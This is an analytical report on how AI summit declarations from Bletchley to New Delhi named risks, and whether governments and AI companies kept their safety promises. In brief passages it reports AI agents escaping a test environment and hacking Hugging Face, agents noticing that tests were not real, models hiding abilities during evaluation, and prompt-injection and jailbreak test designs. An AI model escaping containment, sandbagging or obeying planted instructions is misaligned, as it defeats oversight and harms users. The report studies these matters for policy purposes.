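Trump's return to office in January 2025 does not explain the missing risks in Paris well, because France had renamed the summit before he was elected. RUSI wrote that France rebranded the meeting as an "AI Action Summit" when it was awarded the event, with more attention to innovation and economic opportunity. Ministers in Seoul already referred to "the AI Action Summit in France" in the statement they endorsed on 22 May 2024, more than five months before the American election. CSIS read the new name as a move from safety to the adoption of AI.

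The summit's name didn't determine its whole programme, and France had almost three months between the election and the leaked draft to adjust. RUSI's commentary itself described the summit as partly an adaptation to "post-election political realities". But France kept the passages on the UN and the environment that the US reportedly wanted removed. If France had been rewriting the statement to please Trump, it would presumably have cut those passages first.

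Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer. Macron wanted to attract investment, and CSIS reported that he secured commitments of more than €109 billion. During the summit, participants had to organise presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks themselves, in hotels around Paris.

The host's agenda explains the Paris statement better than the change of US government does, but not completely, because a broad agenda doesn't force a government to leave out dangers. At Seoul, South Korea and Britain had already given innovation and inclusivity the same prominence as safety, and ministers there still endorsed the most detailed wording on weapons and loss of control of any summit in the series. France could also have combined a broad agenda with detailed wording on these risks, but its draft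 did not.

The change of government in the US explains more about the New Delhi declaration. The US endorsed that declaration, which largely avoided what the US had reportedly objected to in Paris. But no published account shows that the Americans asked India to leave out a specific risk, and India had its own reasons to write mainly about access and growth.

### More endorsers, poorer countries and industry

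The number of endorsers grew from 29 at Bletchley to 92 for New Delhi as the wording became vaguer. CSIS argued that consensus was much harder to reach at a summit with participants from more than 100 countries than at one with about 30. Any government can ask to remove a sentence it dislikes, and a larger group contains more governments that might.

The two Seoul texts count against this explanation, since the leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed vaguer wording than the ministers of 27 countries and the EU did the next day. The drafts do too. France's had "XX countries" where the total would go and India's had "(number)", so the hosts had settled on their language about danger before they knew how many governments would sign. They may have kept it bland in the hope that more governments would sign. In that case, the number of endorsers would be the hosts' goal and only indirectly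 a cause of the wording.

The US and China were already competing over AI when they both endorsed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm. Their rivalry therefore doesn't make strong wording impossible, and which countries endorse a declaration doesn't by itself determine how strongly it describes risk.

Another explanation is that developing countries wanted access to AI more than warnings about it. The New Delhi summit was the first in a developing country, and its declaration has sections on AI resources, social empowerment and skills. In Paris, too, governments wrote of an urgent need to narrow inequalities. A desire for access would explain well what the hosts added, but less well what they removed, because a declaration can cover both computing power and weapons. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had all endorsed the Bletchley text, which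 warned of catastrophe and also mentioned the digital divide.

Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, blamed companies. She told AFP that American support for the New Delhi declaration revealed an agenda that was "AI-industry approved". Her view has some basis in the declaration, whose endorsers recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". India also had business at stake. It expected more than $200 billion of investment over two years, and American technology companies announced new deals during the summit.

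But companies had also attended the Bletchley summit, and that didn't prevent strong wording. They don't all want the same thing, either. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity", according to CSIS. Industry influence is also hard to separate from the host's own agenda. A government that uses a summit to attract investors has little reason to emphasize dangers in its declaration, even if no company asks it to leave them out.

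### The same host, 21 months later

France provided an unusually good test of these explanations in November 2026. On 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, Macron hosted another meeting at the Élysée, outside the summit series. The Élysée published its *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) that evening.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published on Government.nl, names dangers that were missing from the French statement of 2025. The signatories wanted to reduce "dangerous misuse, including in the cyber and CBRN [chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear] domains". They also named risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". The declaration also restored the adjective that had disappeared from the Bletchley draft.

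The Dutch page lists nine companies and nine governments, including France, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists ten companies and six countries, so some signatories may have joined or dropped out around publication. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the US didn't sign. China, Google and Meta were also absent from the list.

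A permanent French dislike of the subject can't explain the change, because France had the same president as in February 2025. The most obvious difference is what AI systems had done since then. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. In September the EU, Singapore and 19 other countries responded with a joint call that cited such incidents (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). Neither France nor Britain had signed that call, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), a report from Greece. Both signed the November text seven weeks later.

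Incidents are a good explanation for the reversal. RUSI's commentary had suggested in 2025 that a major incident might make governments take the risks more seriously. But incidents can't explain the earlier decline, because AI was becoming more capable throughout 2024 while governments wrote less about its dangers.

The new text also fits the argument about numbers, since nine governments can agree on more than ninety can, particularly if the doubters stay away. The US again stayed out, so the text fits the argument about the US too. It counts against the simplest version of the industry argument, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral all signed it and so acknowledged the dangers. It also makes Britain's refusal to sign in 2025 look more sincere, since Britain signed a French text that dealt with security threats.

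### What Switzerland wants from Geneva

On 12 August 2026, the Swiss government announced its priorities for the 2027 Geneva summit, under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists them as AI as a driver of innovation, well-being and social progress, and the conditions for its reliable and responsible development and use. In July, NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* had described the second priority as "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* also omits "safe" from its account of the August version. The difference may only be a matter of translation, but "safe" was also dropped between the Paris and New Delhi summits.

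Part of the Geneva summit's purpose, as in France and India, is to promote the host country. BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, argued in a 2026 paper that a summit would strengthen Geneva at a time of crisis for international organisations and draw attention to Swiss work on AI. Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, said at a business forum in September that the most important aim was to show that Switzerland offers the best basis for investing in AI projects, as reported in Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). He also wants minimal regulation. According to Watson's *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, he thinks companies should carry much of the responsibility and the industry should introduce a certification system for good practice.

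In early October, by contrast, members of all six parliamentary groups asked the government to put extreme risks at the centre of the summit and aim for verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations of intent, according to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*. Their motions would instruct the government to work towards international minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models.

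The government's replies in November were mixed. It opposed an earlier motion for international rules on severe AI risks, though Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported that it partly shared the concern. It was willing to accept the cross-party motions but gave no reason, and the National Council, the lower house, has yet to vote on them, according to cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member who supports the motions, wrote in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt* that the government had become keener after some hesitation and now spoke more ambitiously about Geneva. He has an interest in saying so, but the government's decision to accept the motions supports his account.

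Other pressures come from abroad. Visiting New Delhi in October, President Guy Parmelin promised continuity with the Indian summit and praised a Swiss-backed network that shares computing power and research. He also said the themes of the next summit were not yet final (The Tribune, *President Guy Parmelin hails India's leadership at AI Impact Summit 2026*). In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework on AI risks by next year (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). Trump, however, had dismissed the threat of AI destroying humanity as "a HOAX" in September (Business Standard, *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*).

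The rival explanations lead to different expectations for the Geneva text.

| Explanation | What the Geneva text should look like | What would count against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The host's agenda | Mostly innovation and trust, with extreme risks named only if the Swiss government takes up parliament's demand | Detailed dangers in the text although the Swiss never asked for them |
| The US government | Nothing on existential risk or a strong UN role, if the US endorses it | American endorsement of a passage on loss of control |
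| The number of endorsers | General wording from 80 or more governments, or precise wording from a few | Precise wording from 80 or more |
| Demand for access | A prominent section on computing power and research, with little space for dangers | Equally detailed sections on access and on dangers |
| Industry influence | Voluntary measures, perhaps including Rösti's certification | Duties for companies that outsiders can check |
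| Recent incidents | Cyberattacks and loss of control by name | Neither of them, after the events of 2026 |

The Swiss government has ruled that sponsors may not influence the summit's agenda or political results. This should limit the most direct route for industry pressure, though not a host's wish to please investors. The government will also invite mainly the ministers responsible for AI instead of heads of state and government. At Seoul it was the ministers who wrote in detail about weapons and loss of control, so this format may leave more room for specific wording.

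The Swiss will probably have to choose between a precise text and a long list of endorsers that includes the United States. If the National Council passes the motions, an early Swiss draft could well name extreme risks. The negotiations would then resemble those before Bletchley, where the host proposed strong wording and other governments negotiated to weaken it, but the US government is now much less likely to accept the word "catastrophic".

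## What did governments do about the risks they had named?

The ministers at Seoul made the most concrete promise in the summit series, and governments did not keep it. The ministers had hoped to have proposals for risk thresholds ready before the Paris summit in February 2025, but the only work that followed was a consultation, a survey and a panel discussion, and none produced a threshold that governments could adopt. Governments did more to keep several vaguer promises, mostly where an organisation with staff and money already existed to carry them out.

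### The Seoul thresholds

Besides identifying thresholds, ministers at the AI Seoul Summit planned to define which capabilities could make a model a severe risk. They listed factors that might matter in judging a model, including its safeguards, foreseeable misuse and reach. They didn't say which government or organisation would write the proposals, or who would consider them in Paris.

The UK government described the result more ambitiously, as countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". But the ministers had not used the word "shared" about thresholds, and they had promised proposals, which other governments could reject. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said companies would set the level of risk beyond which they wouldn't release a model, and countries would set the level at which risks become severe.

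The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, did much of the public work on the second task. Its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* was open to anyone until 10 September 2024, later extended to 1 October, but only 45 participants commented. Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 experts to respond to 98 statements in a parallel survey, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), and 166 took part.

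The survey used "threshold" for at least four things. A risk threshold combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. A capability threshold depends on what a model can do and which safeguards its developer would need as a result. A red line is a capability that would be unacceptable whatever the safeguards, and a training compute threshold is based on the computing power used to train the model. The Seoul ministers had mixed at least two of these by referring to dangerous capabilities and levels of risk in the same sentence.

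The experts mostly agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to check them, that authorities should be able to enforce them, and that companies should disclose publicly when a model crossed one. They disagreed about how to set a threshold, how many there should be, and what else a company should do after a model crossed one. Some doubted that thresholds suited AI at all. More may have had this doubt than said so, because the survey questions, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledged, may have implied that thresholds were desirable.

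The same doubt came up when the researchers presented early results to an OECD expert group in November 2024. According to the minutes (OECD, 2025), participants compared thresholds to speed limits, which make sense if danger rises steeply above a certain value. Some experts also separated two questions that people tend to merge when they talk about thresholds: how much risk a society should tolerate, which is a value judgement, and how much risk a particular system poses, which is a matter of evidence. Governments could in principle have answered the first question at a summit, but they would still have lacked reliable methods for answering the second.

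On 7 February 2025, three days before the main Paris summit, the OECD and the UK AI Safety Institute held a two-hour official side event on a campus outside the city. The programme, the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, cited the ambition ministers had agreed at Seoul. Speakers included people from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. The session was probably the closest anyone came to meeting the deadline.

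The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the organisers' account of the discussion, explains why a numerical threshold was so hard to set. In aviation, American regulators want the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing to be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Frontier AI has no comparable record of past accidents, the systems keep changing, and people use them for almost anything. Some participants objected that nuclear power had also been new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. The account closes with open questions, including what should happen if a model crosses a threshold.

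Governments could have promised less and still continued the work on risk thresholds. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit* suggested that countries commit in Paris to helping develop international thresholds after the summit. The Paris statement doesn't mention thresholds. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, a commentary published afterwards, said the summit had ignored the Seoul promises "entirely". That is slightly unfair to the organisers of the side event, but accurate about the text that governments endorsed.

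Others have since worked on the problem outside the summits. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains researchers' proposals and describes an October 2024 memorandum in which the Biden administration told federal agencies to identify and prohibit "unacceptable levels of risk" from AI. The memorandum applied to American agencies, so it didn't set a threshold shared by 27 countries.

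No such threshold seems to exist today. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds "no single authoritative and universally accepted set" of thresholds and cites the Seoul goal as still unmet. Companies have published thresholds in their safety frameworks, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the existing definitions as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. A company may, for example, commit to act once its model gives "significant" help to a weapon-maker, without stating what probability of harm it would accept.

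The European Union comes closest to being an exception. Its AI Act, which applies in all 27 member states, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. But the EU had negotiated this figure before the Seoul summit, so it didn't result from the pledge. The figure also determines when a developer takes on extra duties, not when the danger becomes severe. The experts in the OECD survey widely agreed that computing power alone should not decide whether a risk is unacceptable.

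The Seoul ministers had also recognised their role in establishing frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models in their own countries. The EU has its law, but the British government elected in 2024 had promised to regulate frontier development and had not done so by July 2025, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*.

### The safety institutes and their network

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their dangers. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley summit. By October 2024 seven jurisdictions had an institute or something similar, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024). Britain had set aside about £100 million for its institute until 2030 and Canada C$50 million, while the American institute had $10 million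 for 2024 and 2025. The British, American and Japanese institutes could not regulate companies. The EU's AI Office could, but it had a much broader job.

Leaders at the AI Seoul Summit gave these bodies a loosely worded task. The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the annex to their declaration, expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network" and listed steps that this "may include", such as joint evaluations and sharing information about models. A day later, ministers added that their institutes planned to share good practice and test data "as appropriate" and work together on guidelines for safety testing. Neither text set a date for this work.

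The network's ten members nevertheless launched it within six months, in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Kenya was the only African member. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) lists research, testing, guidance and inclusion as priorities, and mentions joint tests that members might run.

They have published three such tests. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second, which examined whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages. The Singapore institute led the work and tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks (tricks to get round a model's safeguards). Another AI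 model graded the answers, and people who knew the languages checked its grades.

Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, though within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaks and strongest for intellectual property. In some languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, a model would warn the user but still give part of the harmful instructions. These findings are only indicative because they rest on two models, mostly a single run per language, and few human graders.

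The third test, in 2025, dealt with agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on cybersecurity. In one task on leaks, an agent had to post tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contained a secret, such as a password. The agent passed if it left that tweet out or asked the user what to do. In other tasks, a file or website contained a hidden instruction telling the agent to send the user's money to somebody else.

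*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the strand on fraud and leaks, one model passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the other about 23 per cent. A failure didn't always mean that the agent did harm, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task and, in some cases, if it couldn't work the tools. The tools were simulated, there were only 156 tasks for each language and model, and a few agents detected that the situation wasn't real. The AI judges were also unreliable, since their verdicts differed from those of human graders on between 15 and 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

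Seah and colleagues said that the institutes wanted to learn how to test agents, and that the scores were not the main purpose. The exercise was useful for this, because the institutes learned that teams should agree in advance on ambiguous tasks, such as whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor, and that translating a tool's code is much harder than translating a question.

The tests only partly match the risks named at Seoul, because neither the language test nor the agent test had a category for chemical or biological weapons or for models that evade human oversight. National institutes do work on weapons risks at home, and they have good reason to be careful with test questions that could help an attacker. Canada's institute has since argued that evaluators should withhold such material even when they publish nearly everything else. The network's published work therefore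 covers fraud, leaks and cyberattacks in the most detail, while the Seoul ministers' text either omitted these risks or mentioned them only in general terms.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) that the institutes also had unequal roles. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and impersonation for the third test and translated and graded material in Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model. Some members that didn't lead had a larger part. France and South Korea ran their own variations, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The United States, which had hosted the launch, is not listed as a participant in the second or third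 test.

### New names, narrower jobs

The institutes continued after the summits' language changed, but several dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain was the first to do so. Its institute was still called the AI Safety Institute at the threshold session on 7 February 2025, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute a week later. The government said the institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

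In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department presented the center as the AI industry's main point of contact in government for testing, but kept it responsible for evaluating cyber, biological and chemical risks. So the British and American governments both continued to work on weapons, a danger they had named at Seoul. Britain dropped its work on bias, which the Bletchley Declaration had mentioned but the Seoul texts had left out.

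The network followed in December 2025, when the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the network would become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The network's 2024 founding statement had mentioned "potential global risks" and minimising harm. The British announcement doesn't use the word "risk", and "safety" occurs only in the network's old name. It stresses trust and adoption, much as the New Delhi declaration did two months later.

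All ten members were still listed, including the United States. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) says that the American centre still convenes the network, but the official announcement names Britain as coordinator.

The members continued their work under the new name. In 2026 they met in Seoul, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and completed their first joint guidance on good practice. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep proper logs. It fulfils most of the plan for safety-testing guidelines that ministers had set out in the same city two years earlier. The guidance concerns how to run a test, but governments still haven't agreed on what result would be too dangerous.

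### Energy, jobs and shared tools

The Paris endorsers promised much less about danger, but some of their projects were easier to deliver. They welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency (IEA), which already collected energy statistics for its member governments. The agency launched it in April 2025, two months after the summit, to gather data on AI's electricity needs and on uses of AI in the energy sector. The observatory has no power to slow the growth in demand that it tracks.

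The public-interest AI platform was already under way when governments endorsed the statement, which says that its "founding members have launched" it. The organisation, Current AI, started with about $400 million in commitments from governments, foundations and companies, and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Its purpose is to pay for open data, tools and other resources that companies might not provide. It addresses unequal access to AI more than any danger from AI itself.

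The network of observatories on jobs is a weaker case. The endorsers didn't say who would set it up, and it's unclear whether the network ever began work. Many national and international bodies already study AI and employment, so a government could cite their work and claim it had kept the promise.

At New Delhi, the endorsers took note of the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary platform for sharing tools, benchmarks and good practice, but did not promise to open it. Brookings did not mention the Commons when it discussed the safety side of the summit three weeks later, though that was too early for the omission to mean much. In late 2026, it remains unclear whether anyone outside the summit's organisers uses the platform.

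### What the delivered promises had in common

The table lists these promises side by side. It includes the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence, because ministers had set a date for that too.

| Subject and summit | Commitment verb | Deadline | Responsible body | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for severe risk (Seoul) | "Plan to collaborate" | Proposals before the Paris summit | None named | Survey, consultation and panel, but no shared threshold |
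| National frameworks for frontier AI (Seoul) | "Recognize our role" | None | Each government | Mixed: EU law, but no British law by July 2025 |
| Network of safety institutes (Seoul) | "Articulate our shared ambition" | None | Safety institutes | Launched in November 2024, three joint tests published |
| Guidelines for safety testing (Seoul) | "Plan to" | None | Safety institutes | First joint guidance in 2026 |
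| Final scientific report (Seoul) | "Look forward to" | Before the Paris summit | Expert panel under Yoshua Bengio | Published in January 2025 |
| AI's energy use (Paris) | "Welcoming" | None | IEA | Observatory launched in April 2025 |
| AI and jobs (Paris) | "Recognize the need" | None | None named | No confirmed network |
| Public-interest AI (Paris) | "Have launched" | None | Founding members | Current AI, with about $400 million in commitments |
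| Trusted AI Commons (New Delhi) | "Take note" | None | None named | Unclear |

Specific wording about danger doesn't predict delivery in this group. The plan to set thresholds failed, although it came with the most precise description of risk in any declaration. Leaders named no particular danger when they called for a network of institutes, and the network was formed within six months. Strong verbs didn't help much either. The verb "plan" was used for both the thresholds, which were not delivered, and the testing guidance, which was. The IEA built an observatory that governments had only welcomed.

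The scientific panel met its deadline, but the threshold work missed the same one. The deadline may still have had some effect, because the OECD and the British institute held their session just before the summit began. Without a deadline, they might have held it later or not at all.

Having a responsible body seems to be the best predictor of whether a promise was delivered. All five promises with a clear result had one, and the three with no named body have no confirmed delivery. National frameworks are a partial exception, since every government was responsible for its own and some still did little. Money also seems to matter, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the body spending it. The British institute had a large budget and led or helped to lead much of the joint work. Singapore's institute, which led most of the language testing, was an agency that the government had funded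 before it became a safety institute.

The tasks were not equally hard, which weakens this pattern. Ten institutes can form a network by agreeing to meet, and few people would object to an observatory that publishes electricity data. To set a threshold, governments would have to agree on how much danger is acceptable, measure it, and then presumably act against a company that exceeded it. If the ministers had given the OECD the job of proposing thresholds and a generous budget, it might have finished on time, but governments could still have refused to adopt its proposal.

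These cases also can't show that naming a risk causes governments to act on it. Britain announced the taskforce that became its safety institute in April 2023, with an initial £100 million, about seven months before it hosted the Bletchley summit and proposed strong language there. Its existing worry about frontier AI can explain both the funding and the language. The IEA would very likely have studied data centres even without the sentence in the Paris summit's statement, since their demand for power was already growing.

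France's actions did not always match the summit texts it endorsed or drafted. It endorsed the Seoul ministers' plan for thresholds in May 2024, then hosted the summit at which the plan lapsed. But just before that summit, it set up a national institute for AI evaluation and security while circulating a draft statement that mentioned neither weapons nor loss of control.

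## What did companies promise at the summits, and did they keep it?

At Seoul, AI companies made firmer promises than governments did, but only partly kept them. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Twelve of the twenty companies that have signed are known to have published one. They chose which risks to cover themselves, and at least three later loosened their frameworks.

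At Bletchley, four large developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given the British institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### How the Seoul commitments work

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, holds a copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax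 and 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025. The deadline for publishing a framework was the Paris summit, which began three days later.

A company that keeps the commitments does the following:

1. It assesses the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It considers what the model can do, where people will use it and how well its safeguards work.
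2. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless somebody reduced them. It should consult trusted outsiders, explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations.
3. It explains how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for instance by changing the model's behaviour or by protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.
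4. It sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It goes on only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the line. If no safeguard can achieve that, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. It keeps improving these methods, gives staff the responsibility and resources to apply them, and reports publicly on how it is doing so. It may hold back details that would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

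Suppose a company decides that a model must never be able to guide a beginner through making a nerve agent, but its testers find that a new model can. The company adds filters, and the testers still get the instructions. Under the fourth step, the company would have to keep the model off the market and stop developing it until its safeguards worked.

This language is stronger than any government used at a summit. The companies wrote that they "will" do these things and "commit not to develop or deploy" a model in the extreme case, whereas the ministers only "plan to collaborate" on thresholds. But the companies also kept some discretion. They used "as appropriate" four times, they judge for themselves whether a model has reached a threshold, and they noted that their approaches "may evolve", provided they explain the changes publicly.

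They also didn't specify which risks they meant. The text refers to "severe risks" throughout, without mentioning biological weapons, attacks on other people's computers or loss of control, so it rates "general" for all three on the naming scale. It mentions cybersecurity only as protection for the companies' own models. Ministers issued a more specific statement a day later, but no company signed it. A company could therefore publish a framework about almost any severe danger and claim to have kept its promise.

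### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

METR, an American research group that tests AI models, publicly lists the frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. An early copy, from soon after the Paris deadline, includes eleven companies, ten of which were among the sixteen original signatories. The other was Magic. One of the ten, xAI, had published only a draft. Nvidia published its framework later, bringing the total to twelve.

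Most of the signatories that lacked a framework still haven't published one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The paper also discusses a policy change of February 2026, so the number of signatories with a published framework was probably still twelve then. It doesn't classify IBM or Samsung as having or lacking a framework. According to METR, IBM has summarised its existing practices but hasn't published a framework.

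None of the three Chinese signatories is among the twelve. Two well-known Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, never signed. Mistral is also missing from the twelve, which is more surprising because it is based in France, the host of the summit where the frameworks were due. It later signed the French text of November 2026, which mentions loss of control.

A company can also publish a framework that falls short of the promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original sixteen companies nine days after the deadline and found that ten, including Meta and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitments. Six of the sixteen had no framework on METR's list, so the other four of the ten presumably had one that the Midas Project considered incomplete. Six companies got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-. The grades are a campaigning group's judgement,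 but anyone can easily check how many frameworks are missing.

### Which risks the companies chose

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025; updated December 2025) compares the twelve frameworks. The table below groups the risks METR found in each.

| Risk | Frameworks that cover it | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, usually with chemical ones | 11 | All except Cohere |
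| Cyberattack | 11 | All except Naver |
| Automated AI research | 6 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Loss of control | 4 | Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, xAI |
| Manipulation or persuasion | 2 | Google DeepMind, Nvidia |
| Unlawful discrimination | 2 | Cohere, Nvidia |

The grouping involves some judgement. Cohere is counted under cyberattack because of its entry on malware. Google DeepMind's "misalignment" and Magic's "autonomous replication and adaptation" count here as loss of control, and a broader definition would add Microsoft's "advanced autonomy". OpenAI might belong there too, because Stelling and colleagues found that it tracks several such dangers, including a model that copies itself or hides its abilities during tests. The total for loss of control is therefore between four and six.

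The risks the companies cover only partly match those the Seoul ministers named. Nearly all the companies cover biological weapons, but at most half cover loss of control, the ministers' other main concern. Most cover cyberattacks, which the ministers left out. Half cover a danger that no summit declaration mentions, which is that an AI system could do the work of AI researchers and so speed up the development of even more capable systems. If that happened, all the other risks could arrive before anyone had prepared for them.

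On weapons, some companies went further than the ministers, who had covered only non-state attackers. Anthropic's policy at the time had one threshold for helping people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, and a higher one for helping the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. OpenAI specified both the attacker and a baseline for comparison. A model reaches the company's "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could provide. This definition is more precise than any summit text, though testers still have to decide what counts as "meaningful".

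Companies seldom explained why they left risks out. Cohere was an exception, excluding radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating AI because it thought the studies behind them lacked mature methods and clear accounts of how harm would follow. OpenAI and Meta published tests for including a risk: it should be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. Stelling and colleagues point out that neither company explained why particular risks fail those tests. The last test would exclude most harms that build up slowly, such as job losses, so even a company that applied the tests carefully would end up with a list much like its current one.

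### How well the frameworks match the promise

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. Each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the total. One or two researchers gave the first scores, from 0 to 100 per cent, and two others checked them. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, OpenAI second with 33 and Cohere last with 8. The median was 18 per cent.

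These scores do not measure compliance with the Seoul commitments, because the benchmark deliberately sets a higher standard. The researchers also judged only what companies had written, not what they do, and SaferAI had helped G42, which came third, to write its framework. Even so, an imaginary company that combined the best passages from all twelve would score 54 per cent. Difficulty alone can't explain the low scores, because some competitor had usually already written something better.

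The companies named loss of control as a danger, but their median score for measures against it was 6 per cent, the lowest for any kind of safeguard. Google DeepMind, for example, wrote that it was researching approaches but did not describe them.

In Seoul, the companies promised to set thresholds, and METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, all but those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't contain. METR lists nine frameworks with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development, but only six companies appear on both lists: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Even these six may not be firmly committed to halting, since Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" when discussing a pause.

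The companies also promised to explain how they chose their thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), from a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, found no such explanation from OpenAI. It noted that Google DeepMind attributed its thresholds to "ongoing analysis" without giving details.

Companies departed most plainly from the text when they changed their frameworks, because they had promised to give reasons for changes. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions from two companies. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to letting outside experts attack its safeguards. The final version, in August, said only that xAI "may" give them access to unredacted versions of its publications. It also dropped specific capability thresholds that had been in the draft. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds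 for cyberattack.

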